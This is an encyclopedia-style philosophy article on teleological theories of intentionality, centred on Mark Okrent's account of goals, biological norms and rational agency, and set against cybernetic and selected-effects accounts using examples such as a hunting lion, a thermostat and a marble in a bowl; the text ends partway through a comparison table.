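# Teleological accounts of intentionality: goals, biological norms and rational agency in animals and machines

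## What intentionality is, and what it means to explain it by goals

A state or act has intentionality if it is about, or directed at, something, which need not exist. A belief that the river has frozen is about the river, and a child's wish for a unicorn is about a unicorn. The word is a technical term. Hoping for rain is intentional in this sense, although nobody hopes on purpose. The content of such a state is what someone believes, wants or fears, for instance that the river has frozen. Teleological accounts of intentionality (from the Greek *telos*, an end or goal) start from the idea, which goes back to Aristotle, that thoughts are about things because the creatures that have them act for goals.

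In the talk *Teleology, Intentionality and Acting for Reasons*, Mark Okrent (2009) approaches intentionality by asking how a lion differs from an iron bar. Perception doesn't distinguish them if perceiving is just responding differently to differences in the environment. The bar does that too, since, given oxygen, it rusts when there is water vapour in the air and otherwise stays as it is. It even responds more reliably than the lion. Near a buffalo, she may crouch, move left, work her way downwind, or do nothing because she is sleepy, not hungry, or facing a whole herd.

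Okrent, a philosopher at Bates College, argues that a response counts as perception only when it helps the thing that responds toward a goal it has. An iron bar rusts in response to moisture, but laws about iron and moisture explain the rust, and the bar has no goal that rusting serves. No comparable law links an upwind buffalo to a lion's crouching, because what the lion does depends on whether she is hunting. When she is, her movements tend to keep the buffalo from noticing her, which makes her more likely to eat it. People say that she sees where the buffalo is because what she does next suits its location, given her goal.

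A sceptic might ask why we can say that the lion has a goal but not that the bar is trying to become rust. Part of Okrent's reply is that eating sustains everything else the lion does. If she eats nothing, or the wrong things, she soon stops hunting and doing everything else. Rusting, by contrast, only uses the bar up.

### Three puzzles about aboutness

Okrent opens the first chapter of *Rational Animals* (2007) with "three central issues concerning intentionality" that have long troubled philosophers.

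One problem is explaining how intentionality fits into a physical world. Physics describes things by their mass, charge, position and similar properties, none of which makes one thing *about* another. A firing neuron has causes and effects, but so does a patch of rust. A complete physical description of the neuron would not mention buffalo, even if the neuron belonged to a lion that was thinking about them.

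Intentional states can also be about things that are absent or don't exist. An ordinary relation requires both of the things it relates, so a lion cannot bite a buffalo that isn't there, although she can look for one. In the nineteenth century, astronomers searched for Vulcan, a planet that was supposed to circle the sun inside the orbit of Mercury but does not exist. Their beliefs were not about nothing, and they were not about Mercury either, so it is hard to see what relation those beliefs could have stood in, and to what.

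The remaining puzzle concerns normativity. A norm is a standard by which something counts as going right or wrong, and intentional states seem to come with such standards. A belief can be false, for example, and a lion can mistake a rock for a calf. No such standard applies to the iron bar's response to humidity, so that response can't be a mistake.

Philosophers disagree about whether this last puzzle is really about norms. Georges Rey (2007), in *Resisting normativism in psychology*, opposes what he calls "Normativism", the claim that any adequate theory of intentional states must bring in considerations of value that the natural sciences can do without. One can accept that beliefs are true or false and still deny that anything follows about what anyone ought to do. If Rey is right, the puzzle is smaller, but a theory would still have to explain how a physical state can be mistaken at all.

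### Goals, functions and norms

Ordinary speech runs "goal" and "function" together, since both answer the question "what is it for?". The teleological account needs them apart.

Behaviour is goal-directed when it occurs in order to bring about a possible state of affairs, whether or not the agent represents that state. The state is the behaviour's goal. When a lion creeps through the grass in order to eat a buffalo, the goal is her eating the buffalo. A function is what a part or trait is supposed to do, as the heart is supposed to pump blood, and failing to do it is a malfunction.

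A part has its function for as long as it is that part, while a goal lasts only as long as a particular stretch of behaviour. Okrent points out that a healthy heart is always pumping, whereas a healthy lion hunts only some of the time. The lion can rest for an hour without anything being wrong with it, but the heart cannot.

Failure differs too. A lion who charges and misses has failed, and yet her eyes, legs and heart may all have worked exactly as they should. So there is a norm for the hunt as well as a norm for the heart, and a creature can fall short of the one while meeting the other. (Okrent's own usage is a little looser. Following Aristotle, he also speaks of the heart as acting in order to pump blood. What sets the lion apart, for him, is that something in *her* has to explain why she has this goal now and did not have it an hour ago.)

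A biological norm is a standard by which an organism's activity counts as success or failure for that organism. The lion's hunt is subject to such a norm even if nobody holds her to it. In Okrent's sense, she has a reason to hide from the buffalo if hiding would help her catch it, whether or not she or anyone else ever formulates the thought.

### Which comes first, the thought or the goal

Someone walks to the fridge to get milk. The usual explanation is that she wants milk and believes there is milk in the fridge, and that these two states cause her legs to move. Her walk is "for" milk because the desire that caused it is a desire for milk. On this view, behaviour gets its goal from the content of a mental state. We then have to explain how the mental state got its content, and that explanation would be circular if it appealed to the goals of behaviour.

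Okrent reverses the order of explanation. He holds that behaviour can be goal-directed without depending on contentful states, and that mental states get their content from their role in goal-directed behaviour. The lion, for example, sometimes hunts and sometimes doesn't in much the same surroundings, so some state of hers must make the difference. On his account, that state is a desire, and what it is a desire *for* follows from the goal of the behaviour it helps to explain.

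The lion's goal of catching a buffalo stays the same, but her movements vary. She crouches when the buffalo is upwind and the grass is high, and may begin to circle when it is downwind but not yet aware of her. Her perception of the situation explains these movements. The buffalo's position can't explain them by itself, since she sometimes misjudges it and acts on the misjudgement. The content of her perception is the condition under which her movements would be a good way to catch a buffalo. If she crouches as a lion should when the buffalo is upwind, then she perceives it as upwind, rightly or wrongly.

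This makes the content fairly fine-grained without requiring any words in the lion's head. If a piece of meat is poisoned, the lion wants it as meat and not as poison, even though the meat and the poison are the same lump. Okrent says this because her eating belongs to a larger pattern of activity in which meat has a place. Whether a description of what someone wants is correct can depend on how it picks out the object, a feature philosophers call intensionality, with an *s*.

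His one strong reason for preferring this order is that plants, and simple animals such as wasps, seem to do things to achieve ends, though he denies that they have beliefs or desires. If he is right about them, not all goals can come from contentful states. But a defender of the usual order will say that a plant has goals only figuratively, in the way that water seeks its level. Settling this dispute requires an account of acting for a goal that makes no use of representations and still excludes water, rather than more examples of plants.

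Near the end of the talk, Okrent acknowledges that his position leaves him with two problems. He must explain what acting for a goal is, if it is not acting on a representation, and how explanations by goals can be compatible with causal explanations of the same events. He was already over time, and he referred his audience to the book.

Okrent's argument also assumes that intentional states are the states that serve in rational explanations of what agents do, and that their role in these explanations fixes their content. He does not need to defend this premise against his main opponents in the talk, who follow Kant in tying action for reasons to the representation of principles, because they accept it too. Others may reject it because they think that a belief about the number of stars in a distant galaxy, for example, has its content independently of anything the believer might do.

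### Acting for an end that never comes about

The main promise of the reversed order is that it makes missing objects less mysterious. The astronomers who looked for Vulcan pointed telescopes at the sky close to the sun and worked from tables of Mercury's motion. The telescopes, the sky and the tables all existed. Their activity was a search for Vulcan because of how these dealings with real things fit together and what would have counted as success. The search did not require a relation between the astronomers and a planet.

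Okrent complains that "final cause" is a poor translation of Aristotle, whose phrase is closer to "the for-the-sake-of". A goal is a possible state of affairs, and a merely possible state can't cause anything. Explaining behaviour by a goal therefore doesn't require the goal to exist already, or ever. A hunt is still for catching a buffalo even if the buffalo gets away. If desires and beliefs get their content from their role in such behaviour, the same reasoning explains how they too can be about what isn't there.

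On this view, failure makes sense only against a background of success. Okrent holds that acting for ends logically requires an agent to achieve its immediate goal in most of what it does over time, although any particular kind of attempt may usually fail. The search for Vulcan fits this fairly well. Astronomers never found Vulcan, but they found many other things, and much the same reasoning had led them to Neptune in 1846.

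Two worries remain. The first is that if a goal is a *possible* state of affairs, it is unclear what to say about a geometer who tries to square the circle with ruler and compass, which is mathematically impossible. She is certainly trying to do something. Perhaps we can describe her by smaller goals that are possible, such as drawing this line and bisecting that one, but that description leaves out what she is trying to achieve. The second worry is that "in order to" may presuppose the aboutness it is meant to explain. The proposal succeeds only if we can say what makes a search a search *for Vulcan* without mentioning the searchers' thoughts of Vulcan. This looks feasible for a lion tracking food but a good deal harder for the astronomers, so an account that starts from lions will need additions to cover astronomers.

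### Okrent's layers, and where he sets them out

All living things, including bacteria, are subject to norms, because some ways of acting keep them alive and others don't. Plants and wasps act for goals without believing or wanting anything. Lions and dogs pursue their goals flexibly, respond to new conditions in new ways and correct their mistakes, and Okrent considers this enough for them to have beliefs and desires. Humans can also act on principles and use language. Each of these levels depends on the ones below it but can exist without the ones above.

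Okrent, born in 1947, came to this view through Martin Heidegger, the German philosopher who gave practical dealings with things priority over detached thought. He received his doctorate from Yale in 1972, took a post at Bates the same year, and published his first book, *Heidegger's Pragmatism*, in 1988 (*Resume*, 2019). He develops the teleological view in two later books. One of them, *Rational Animals* (2007), moves from goals without intentions, through instrumental rationality, to human practical reason. According to the summary in the University of Pennsylvania's library catalogue, it treats instrumentally rational action as a kind of goal-directed behaviour distinguished by its novelty and flexibility. The 2009 talk, given at the University of New Hampshire according to Bates College's list of his publications (2010), briefly defends several of the book's claims.

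The second book, *Nature and Normativity* (published in 2017, copyright 2018), shifts the emphasis from goals to norms. The publisher's description lists three questions: whether organisms' behaviour can legitimately be evaluated by norms, whether some of it happens *because* it should, and whether human thought and language are one species' form of such behaviour. Okrent answers yes to all three.

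Okrent starts from the goals of whole organisms, so it would be loose to call his theory an account of content in terms of evolved biological functions. Justin Garson, reviewing *Nature and Normativity*, reports that Okrent grounds norms in the organism's need to perpetuate its own existence. On this view, a living thing is an unlikely pattern of chemical reactions that keeps itself going, and what it should do depends on what will keep it going. Okrent contrasts his view with that of Ruth Millikan, for whom a trait's function depends on its history of selection. Garson complains that he ignores nearly everyone else, including many earlier writers who started from the organism's struggle to persist. The complaint seems fair, and it means that Okrent's foundations are less new than a reader of his book might suppose. In his account, evolution explains how there came to be animals that learn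 from their mistakes, and later animals that reason about what to do, but the standard they meet or miss comes from the need to stay alive.

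## What makes behaviour goal-directed

People attribute goals to a bacterium swimming toward oxygen, a tadpole turning into a frog, and a rat finding its way out of a maze, but they don't always mean the same thing. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) separates three debates that use the word. In the mid-twentieth century, biologists and philosophers debated how to understand the apparent purposiveness of living processes in general, including embryonic development and the control of body temperature. Scientists who study animal minds use "goal-directed" more narrowly, for behaviour that results from a mental representation of a goal. Evolutionary biologists often write as if an organism were a rational agent trying to survive and reproduce. They may say, for instance, that a female rat kills her malformed pups because she knows they will die anyway and would rather save her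 resources.

These uses of "goal-directed" are easy to confuse. An insect that flies toward a light is goal-directed in the mid-century sense, yet researchers who study animal minds cite it as a typical case of behaviour that isn't. Okrent's question belongs to the mid-century debate, because he asks what it is to act for a goal when the agent may represent nothing at all. Like the evolutionary biologists, he organises an animal's behaviour around ends such as survival, but he means it literally when he writes about the rat's reasons, whereas a biologist may not.

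### Steering by error

The mid-century debate about goal-directed behaviour began with machines. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) offered a definition of such behaviour meant to cover both animals and machines. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's war work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

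"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) defines an object's behaviour as goal-directed when the object supplies the energy for what it does, and the gap between its present state and some final state controls what it does next. Engineers call this kind of control negative feedback because the returning signal reduces the gap.

A thermostat wired to a heater is set to 20 °C. When the sensor registers 17 °C, the gap switches on the heater, which supplies heat until the gap closes. Both parts of the condition hold, so the goal is a room at 20 °C. A clock was designed for a purpose but does not meet the condition, because its hands aren't moving toward any particular final state. A target-seeking torpedo does meet it, and Rosenblueth and colleagues call such machines intrinsically purposeful.

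Rosenblueth and colleagues write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to need negative feedback, but two of their own examples conflict with this. The first is a snake that strikes at a frog too fast to correct the movement by sight once it has begun. They classify the strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback. The second is a patient with a diseased cerebellum who tries to drink from a glass. His hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears his mouth, and he spills the water. They compare him to a machine whose feedback lacks damping and so becomes positive at certain frequencies. If purposeful behaviour strictly requires negative feedback, he stops acting for the sake of a drink just when he begins to miss his mouth, even though he is trying to drink the whole time.

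### Persistence and plasticity

Gerd Sommerhoff (1950), Richard Braithwaite (1953) and Ernest Nagel (1961, 1977) tried to identify goal-directedness by a wider pattern of behaviour, which need not involve feedback. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, sums up their shared idea in two conditions. A system is *plastic* with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting points or by different causal routes. It is *persistent* if, within some range, it compensates for disturbances that would otherwise have prevented the outcome. A falcon heads for its prey from anywhere in the field and changes course when the prey moves.

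Sommerhoff, Braithwaite and Nagel emphasised different features of goal-directed behaviour. Sommerhoff stressed that the response matches its circumstances, so that if the circumstances had been different, the response would have differed in just the way the outcome required. Braithwaite stressed plasticity, which he measured by the range of conditions under which the behaviour would still reach its goal. Nagel's favourite example was the water content of human blood, which stays at about 90%. When someone drinks or sweats, the kidneys adjust how fast they remove water from the blood, and the muscles adjust how fast they release water into it.

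The thermostat also meets these conditions. It brings the room to 20 °C whether the room starts at 12 °C or 18 °C, and it runs the heater longer if someone opens a window. It can do this only within limits, since a heater can't cool a room in July, but the conditions allow for limits.

Suppose, though, that the sensor is faulty and reads three degrees too low. The thermostat now holds the room at 23 °C, as plastically and persistently as it used to hold it at 20 °C. By these conditions its goal is 23 °C and nothing has gone wrong. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, objects more generally that these conditions assign a defective system the wrong goal. Nagel and his allies might accept this result, because they hold that a machine's goal depends on its present organisation and not on what its designer wanted. The result is a much more serious problem for anyone who hopes to explain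 norms by goals, because it must be possible to fall short of a norm.

### Behaviour that occurs because of what it leads to

Charles Taylor, in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), focused on why the behaviour occurs. His condition is roughly that *behaviour B has the goal G if B occurs because the situation is one in which B is required for G.* He held that in real purposive behaviour the law that mentions the goal is basic and does not follow from a mechanical law. The thermostat fails this requirement. Its heater comes on when the room needs warming only because it follows a simpler rule, which is to come on whenever the sensor is colder than the setting. With an ice pack on the sensor, the heater runs in a hot room. The drawback of Taylor's requirement is that if physiologists one day explain the lion's crouching by the workings of her nerves, it will follow that she never had goals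 either.

In the 1970s, Larry Wright proposed a condition for goal-directedness that doesn't require basic laws of purpose: *B is for the sake of G if B tends to bring about G, and B occurs because it tends to bring about G.* A rat that has learned to press a lever for food satisfies this condition, since it presses now because pressing has produced food before. The thermostat satisfies it through its maker, who connected the heater to the sensor because running the heater tends to warm the room. The thermostat's goal is a derived goal, one that a thing has only because a designer or user gave it.

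Philosophers have disagreed about how much psychology Wright's "because" implies. *Operant Conditioning and a Paradox of Teleology* defends his analysis against Douglas Porpora's criticism and agrees that some behaviour learned through reward counts as goal-directed by Wright's standard. But it also observes that the common-sense treatment of some disputed examples suggests a close connection between goals and notions like belief and desire. If this connection is essential, Okrent can't use goals to explain belief and desire.

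### The ball in the bowl

A marble released anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom, and it returns there if nudged. It is therefore both plastic and persistent with respect to resting at the bottom, but nobody thinks it is trying to get there. Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem, because countless things that settle into a steady state behave in the same way.

The 1943 definition rules the ball out because the ball does not supply its own energy. Wright's does too, because the ball rolls downhill on account of its weight and the slope, whether or not rolling leads to the bottom. The ball is mainly a problem for accounts based on persistence and plasticity, so Nagel added a requirement that the variables in a goal-directed system be independent, meaning that within certain limits any value of one is compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. The variables in the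 bowl are not independent, because the ball's distance from the centre determines the force pushing it back. If a ball of mass *m* lies a small distance *x* from the centre of a bowl with radius of curvature *R*, that force is about *mgx/R*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity.

Bedau considers several readings of this requirement and finds a problem case for each. If it is enough that two independent variables govern the system, a pendulum hanging from a rubber band qualifies, because temperature changes the length of the band and gravity pulls on the bob. If two independent forces must restore the system, a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet beneath it qualifies. If the disturbances must be independent of the forces that counter them, the requirement excludes the regulation of water in the blood, where the two are supposed to balance each other.

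In 1977 Nagel replied that the variables need to be independent only apart from the balance that the system itself brings about. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that controls the speed of a steam engine. When the governor is not attached to the engine, any spread of the arms can go with any engine speed. The way the parts are connected links the spread to the speed, and no law of nature does this alone. Bedau answers that the same is true of the bowl, because if we shatter the bowl, the ball no longer returns when pushed. This seems right both in mechanics and by common sense, since the governor and the bowl both depend on general laws together with a particular arrangement of parts.

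Garson reports that Nagel came to think that whether a system is goal-directed depends on how humans analyse it, but Okasha reads Nagel's 1977 article as treating goal-directedness as an objective property. Either way, Okrent cannot make goals depend on human analysis because, as Garson points out, Okrent wants to use goals to explain how creatures that analyse things came to exist. Bedau's simpler objection to making goals depend on human analysis is that caring whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl doesn't give the marble a goal.

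Bedau thinks the marble has no goal because it doesn't benefit from returning. He imagines a creature whose sense of balance depends on a small ball in a bowl-shaped organ. The ball moves exactly as the marble does, but its movement serves a goal because it is good for the creature. He means that the movement promotes the creature's own interests, which it has whatever anyone else thinks of them. In his view, a plant has such interests, but the whirlpool in a draining bath does not, even though it needs water to continue. Benefit isn't sufficient for a goal, since rain is good for the plant but does not fall for its sake, and Bedau claims only that benefit is part of what the marble lacks. Still, his example makes it hard to believe that a more complicated causal mechanism would ever be enough to give a marble a goal.

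### The mouse that never appears

Much goal-directed behaviour never reaches its goal. For example, a salmon may swim back to the stream where it hatched after the stream has dried up. Okasha uses this case against accounts that rely on feedback alone, since a goal that no longer exists can't send signals to the fish. The case is just as much of a problem for an account that identifies a system's goal by watching the system reach it.

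Garson refers readers to Israel Scheffler's "Thoughts on Teleology" (1959) for the classic difficulties. Tugby takes an example from Scheffler's 1963 book, in which a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and no mouse comes out. If we drop the requirement that such behaviour succeed, we still have to explain what makes the cat's goal a mouse rather than, say, a bird, since its crouching is compatible with either.

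The natural reply is that if a mouse had come out, the cat would have chased and caught it. Tugby shows how hard it is to turn this reply into a definition. Suppose that the cat's owner would have offered it some salmon as soon as a mouse appeared, and that the cat would have lost interest in the mouse. The conditional is then false, although the cat was waiting for a mouse. We could add "provided that the cat kept the same psychological states", but for Okrent this would defeat the purpose, because the states that matter are presumably desires. This repair also fails for a bird of prey that never catches anything because its prey casts confusing shadows, since the bird's psychological states don't change.

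Scheffler himself noticed the opposite difficulty. The cat would also have gone after a bowl of cream if one had appeared, so a test of this kind gives the cat a goal it didn't have when it crouched. Saying that the cat would catch the mouse *if there were no obstacles* doesn't help either. We can't list every possible obstacle, and if we define an obstacle as whatever keeps the cat from the mouse, the claim is a tautology.

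Taylor and Wright also have trouble when the thing sought is absent. If there is no mouse in the hole, the situation does not require the cat to crouch. Taylor could appeal to the situation as the cat takes it to be, but this assumes from the outset that the cat has a contentful state. Wright can say that crouching at mouseholes generally tends to produce mice. This works well for cats but badly for the search for Vulcan, because searching for a planet that doesn't exist does not tend to produce one.

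Tugby suggests that we stop trying to reduce goals to anything else. He proposes that directedness toward an outcome may be a real power that some systems have, and that this power makes the conditionals true when they are true. Okasha concludes instead that goals are objective only if goal-directed processes share something inside the system, and he thinks the best candidate is an inner state, not necessarily conscious, that represents the goal. Okrent needs goals that don't depend on representations of any kind, so he can accept Tugby's suggestion but not Okasha's, and Tugby's leaves the nature of goals largely unexplained.

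### Cheese, and what comes after it

Garson calls a slightly different difficulty "multiple goals". A mouse runs to some cheese and eats it, taking different routes and getting around obstacles on the way. It always defecates after eating cheese, so its behaviour is just as plastic and persistent with respect to defecating as to eating the cheese. This raises the question of whether the mouse runs for the sake of both.

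One way to separate two results that occur together is to interfere with one of them. Wright discusses freshwater plankton that change their depth during the day. He takes the goal of this behaviour to be a constant level of light, because experiments with lamps show that the plankton respond to light. He takes its function to be a constant supply of oxygen. (Okasha thinks the advantage is more likely to be something like avoiding predators, but the goal would still differ from the function.) We could test the mouse in the same way, by giving it a drug that blocks its bowels. If it had been running to the cheese in order to defecate, it should now try some other means, and presumably it won't.

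This gives the right answer about defecation, but the same reasoning implies that nourishment was not the mouse's goal either. If the cheese is a tasty imitation with no nourishment in it, the mouse may well run to it as eagerly as before, at least for a while. An account like Okrent's can't accept that conclusion, because it ties the goal of eating to what eating does for the animal's life.

### Okrent's formula

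Okrent changes what we have to look at. To find out what a piece of behaviour is for, he asks what kind of agent produced it and where that kind of agent is in its life. The review of *Rational Animals* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reproduces his formula from page 83 of the book. It says what follows when we say that an agent S does B for the sake of G. Taken apart, it has four clauses:

1. S is a certain type of organic agent.
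2. Agents of that type have an intrinsic goal, G\*.
3. They typically accomplish G\* by first realising G, and they realise G by doing something similar to B.
4. B occurs because S is now at the stage of its life process at which agents of its type do this.

An intrinsic goal is one that an agent has because of the kind of thing it is, not because someone assigned it. In Okrent's example of the lion, every variable has a value.

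| In the formula | What it stands for | The lion |
|---|---|---|
| S | the agent | this lioness |
| Type | the kind of organic agent she is | lion |
| G\* | the intrinsic goal of that kind | staying alive in the way lions do |
| G | the goal of this behaviour | eating a buffalo |
| B | the behaviour | crouching in high grass |
| Stage | the point in the life process that explains B | hungry, and near a buffalo that she could catch |

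Lions stay alive by eating animals such as buffalo, which they catch by crouching in the grass, among other things. This lioness is crouching because she is at a point in her life when lions do that. If she had eaten an hour ago and were lying in the same grass to keep out of the sun, her body might be in the same position, but clause 4 would not hold and she would not be lying there for the sake of eating a buffalo.

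The stage is better described as hunger and a nearby buffalo than as "hunting", because hunting is already something one does for a goal. These conditions don't guarantee that she will hunt.

Clause 4 resembles Wright's second condition, because both explain why the behaviour occurs. But Wright explains it by what B itself tends to bring about, while Okrent explains it by a pattern in the lives of agents of a certain type. So Okrent's formula doesn't require that this particular crouching make a meal more likely. In *Teleology, Intentionality and Acting for Reasons*, Okrent says that some of what agents do for an end makes the end less likely, and that raising the probability of a goal is too crude an idea to serve as a definition.

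### Why an agent can't have only one goal

Okrent calls goals "strongly holistic". Goals are holistic because nothing can have one goal without having others, and strongly so because each must stand in particular relations to the others. According to the review, he compares them to the natural numbers. The number 6 could not exist without other numbers, and it has to come after 5 and before 7.

Eating a buffalo has a place of this kind in what the lion does. She gets close without being seen, catches the buffalo and eats it, and the meal makes other things possible, such as the next hunt. If she did nothing but crouch, nothing would make the crouch an attempt to eat. The thermostat is in roughly that position, because its one steady outcome contributes to nothing else it does, although it contributes to much of what people do.

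We guess the goal of an animal's action from what we know of its life as a whole, which we learn in turn from its particular actions. The review calls this a hermeneutic circle, a term from the theory of interpretation for how understanding a sentence and understanding the text it belongs to depend on each other.

Okrent's idea also appears in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, where Barandiaran and Rama describe goals as temporary attractors, states that an animal's interaction with its surroundings tends toward for a time. The bottom of the bowl is also an attractor for the ball, but on their account an animal's goals are distinctive because they belong to a network of means and ends connected to the maintenance of the whole system.

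Holism also helps explain why Okrent treats general success as a logical requirement for having goals, and not just a biological fact about animals that would otherwise starve. A crouch counts as a step toward eating because it belongs to a life in which such steps usually succeed. Without that background, the animal's movements would have no goals, so they couldn't even count as failures. Okrent describes the requirement as the original form of the principle of charity, the rule in philosophy of language that one can't interpret people at all without taking most of their beliefs to be true.

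The requirement concerns immediate goals, so even a lion that loses the buffalo has succeeded at many things, such as keeping her footing, staying downwind and creeping closer. But her record depends on whether we count the failed hunt as one action or as two hundred small movements, most of which succeeded. Okrent needs these movements to be real parts of what she is doing, and holism gives him some reason to say that they are.

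The word "typically" in clause 3 raises a related problem. A cod may lay millions of eggs in a season, and nearly all of the young die early. If "typically" meant "in most cases", young cod would not be agents with the goal of staying alive. It has to mean something like "in the way that successful individuals succeed". That reading is reasonable, but it makes the success of a few individuals the standard for the rest, and counting successes alone would not justify this.

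### How the formula does on the hard cases

The formula does best with missing objects, because it doesn't require G to come about. The salmon's stream has dried up, but salmon reproduce by first reaching the stream where they hatched, and they reach it by swimming as this one is swimming. This salmon swims because it is at that stage of reproduction, so it swims for the sake of reaching a stream that no longer exists. The formula also handles Scheffler's cat. Cats feed themselves by crouching at holes and catching what comes out, and they don't get cream that way, so the formula rules out cream as the cat's goal, which the conditional test failed to do. But it doesn't settle whether the goal is a mouse, a small animal or food, because all of these descriptions fit the lives of cats equally well.

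The search for Vulcan remains difficult to explain. Finding Vulcan is not part of any typical way human beings stay alive. According to the review, Okrent allows an action to have a one-off goal if the action makes sense as a contribution to the typical goals of the agent's kind. An astronomer's search might contribute to earning a living or a reputation, but so would a search for some other planet. Something else must therefore make it a search for Vulcan.

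In the cheese case, the formula rules out results that do nothing for the mouse. If the mouse drops crumbs and ants carry them off, it does not eat in order to feed ants, because feeding ants is not part of how mice stay alive. Garson's own example is harder to rule out. A mouse has to get rid of its waste to live, so mice stay alive partly by defecating, and they bring this about by eating. Clause 3 therefore seems to hold. Okrent could reply that defecating has its own place in the mouse's life, after digestion, and that the mouse runs to the cheese because it is at the feeding stage. That is a fair reply, but it assumes that we already know which of the later results the feeding stage is for.

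The ball fails clause 1 because it is not an organic agent. Okrent can say this without assuming that the ball has no goals, because he distinguishes living things by how they maintain themselves. A living thing keeps itself going and so stays away from equilibrium with its surroundings, while the ball rolls into equilibrium and remains there. This separates animals from pendulums and marbles better than any count of independent variables, though flames remain a problem, because a candle flame also keeps itself away from equilibrium. The thermostat fails clause 1 too, so under the formula it has no goal of its own, however well it controls the temperature. Rosenblueth and colleagues would have thought this arbitrary, since the torpedo steers toward its target as the falcon steers toward its prey.

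A good deal therefore depends on the intrinsic goal, G\*. The review reports that it need not be survival. It can also be reproduction, and which one we assign depends on our understanding of the type of creature. This flexibility helps with Pacific salmon, which spawn once and die, but it also means that the problem of multiple goals returns for intrinsic goals. If we learn what a salmon's life is for by seeing where its behaviour leads, two people might arrive at different intrinsic goals that each consistently explain every movement the fish makes. It is hard to find a rival explanation that fits a lion's hunting, resting, mating and care of cubs, but much easier to find one for a bacterium, which does far fewer things.

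## Where the standard of success and failure comes from in living things

A lion that loses the buffalo has failed, and a heart that can't pump is defective. Both judgments require a standard that the lion or the heart falls short of. For a faulty thermostat, the standard comes from the maker, who wanted the room at 20 °C. A lion has no maker, and Okrent can't appeal to what she wants either, because he explains her wants by her goals and her goals by the kind of life she leads. He needs a standard that applies to her before anyone, including her, has thought of it.

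Philosophers have looked for the standard of success and failure in the evolutionary past of an organism's parts and in the way those parts maintain one another now. Okrent looks for it in what it is to be alive. These proposals have the same implications for most healthy animals, so we distinguish them by looking at unusual cases.

### What past selection favoured

Larry Wright suggested in 1973 that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, 2009) gives the version from his 1976 book: *the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there.* For example, pumping blood is the heart's function because it explains why hearts are there and is a consequence of their being there.

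In 1976 the philosopher Christopher Boorse gave a counterexample to Wright's definition of function. Chlorine leaks from a crack in a laboratory hose and knocks out the scientist who was about to mend it. The crack is still there because it lets out gas, and the gas escapes because the crack is there. Wright's definition therefore implies, absurdly, that the function of the crack is to let out gas.

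Ruth Millikan, in her 1984 book, and Karen Neander keep Wright's idea but specify the kind of "because" involved. On their account, *a trait has the function F if natural selection favoured earlier instances of the trait because they did F.* F is then called a selected effect. The crack has no function because it doesn't descend from earlier cracks that spread because they leaked. A heart has the function of pumping even if it is too malformed to pump, because its function depends on what ancestral hearts did. Thumping is not its function, since no ancestor left more offspring because its heart made a noise.

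This avoids the problem of the thermostat that reads three degrees too low, which counted as a good 23 °C thermostat when we looked only at its present behaviour. But Mossio and colleagues object that, on this account, a trait's function has nothing to do with what the trait does for the animal that has it. They call this "epiphenomenalism", a term they take from Christensen and Bickhard. A physiologist who explains what kidneys are for seems to be describing the animal being studied, not its remote ancestors.

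Defenders can reply that present performance can fall short of a standard only if the standard is independent of it. That is fair, but it doesn't help with the earliest cells. Nothing in them had a function until selection had acted on them, yet they were already alive and could die. Selection requires some organisms to survive and reproduce better than others, so it seems that there were better and worse ways to be a cell before there were any selected effects.

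### What keeps an organism going now

The organisational account finds functions in the way a living system's parts maintain one another in the present. According to Mossio and colleagues, a trait T of a system S has a function if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. T contributes to maintaining the organisation of S.
2. That organisation produces and maintains T.
3. S is organisationally differentiated, which means that it makes distinct structures that contribute to its upkeep in different ways.

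The heart pumps blood, which brings nutrients to the cells, carries away waste and steadies the body's temperature and acidity. The body in turn builds and repairs the heart, along with the lungs, the liver and its other parts. Mossio and colleagues call this kind of loop organisational closure. Oxygen also helps maintain the body, but the body doesn't produce it, so they class it as useful without assigning it a function.

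The loop fits Wright's definition of function. The heart is there because it pumps, since if it didn't, the body would die and the heart with it. This loop runs within a single life, and the explanation does not depend on a history of selection.

Not every function is indispensable. People can live without sight, and someone who goes blind finds new ways of getting food and moving around. Mossio and colleagues describe this as a shift from one "regime of self-maintenance" to another, and say eyes have a function in any regime that relies on seeing. They also allow a trait to have secondary functions in more complex regimes. A nose warms and moistens air, but it may have the secondary function of holding up glasses. This follows from the definition, because seeing better helps a person maintain the body that maintains the nose.

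Mossio and colleagues derive the standard from the same loop. A system of this kind must behave in certain ways or it will cease to exist, so they conclude that the conditions of its existence are the norms of its activity.

### Life as an unlikely pattern

Okrent's standard applies to the whole organism. According to Garson, Okrent holds that a living thing is an unlikely pattern of chemical reactions that perpetuates itself, and that what it does is right for it if the result is more life and wrong if the result is death. Okrent writes that life carries with it "its own norms of appropriate interactions with its environment". He thinks that all other norms, including those of carpentry and grammar, come from this one.

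Okrent notices that self-perpetuation isn't enough to make something alive. The solar system's parts also interact in a lasting pattern, and nobody thinks it is alive. He therefore adds that an organism adapts. If its surroundings had been different in certain ways, it would, within limits, have behaved differently in ways that tended to keep it alive.

Garson recognises this as the old plasticity and persistence of the cybernetic tradition. Okrent also uses it to defend a bolder claim, that organisms do some things *because* they should. A bacterium that swims left toward sugar would have swum right if the sugar had been there instead. Since what it does varies with what it should do, Okrent thinks we are justified in explaining the first by the second.

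His definition specifies what a bacterium should do, but not what any part of it is for. We can work that out by asking what each part contributes to the bacterium's life, and the result will look much like the organisational account. The selected-effects account instead begins with parts and doesn't directly specify what the whole animal should do.

### Four awkward cases

The definitions come apart on the following cases. Some of these verdicts are inferences from a definition and not anything its defenders have written.

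| Case | Selected effects | Organisational account | Okrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A heart too malformed to pump well | It malfunctions, because selection favoured hearts that pumped | It malfunctions, compared with other hearts of its class | It is bad for the organism, which will die sooner |
| The wing of a kiwi, which can't fly | Its function is still flight, unless only recent selection counts | It once had the function of flight but no longer does | It matters only if it helps or harms the kiwi |
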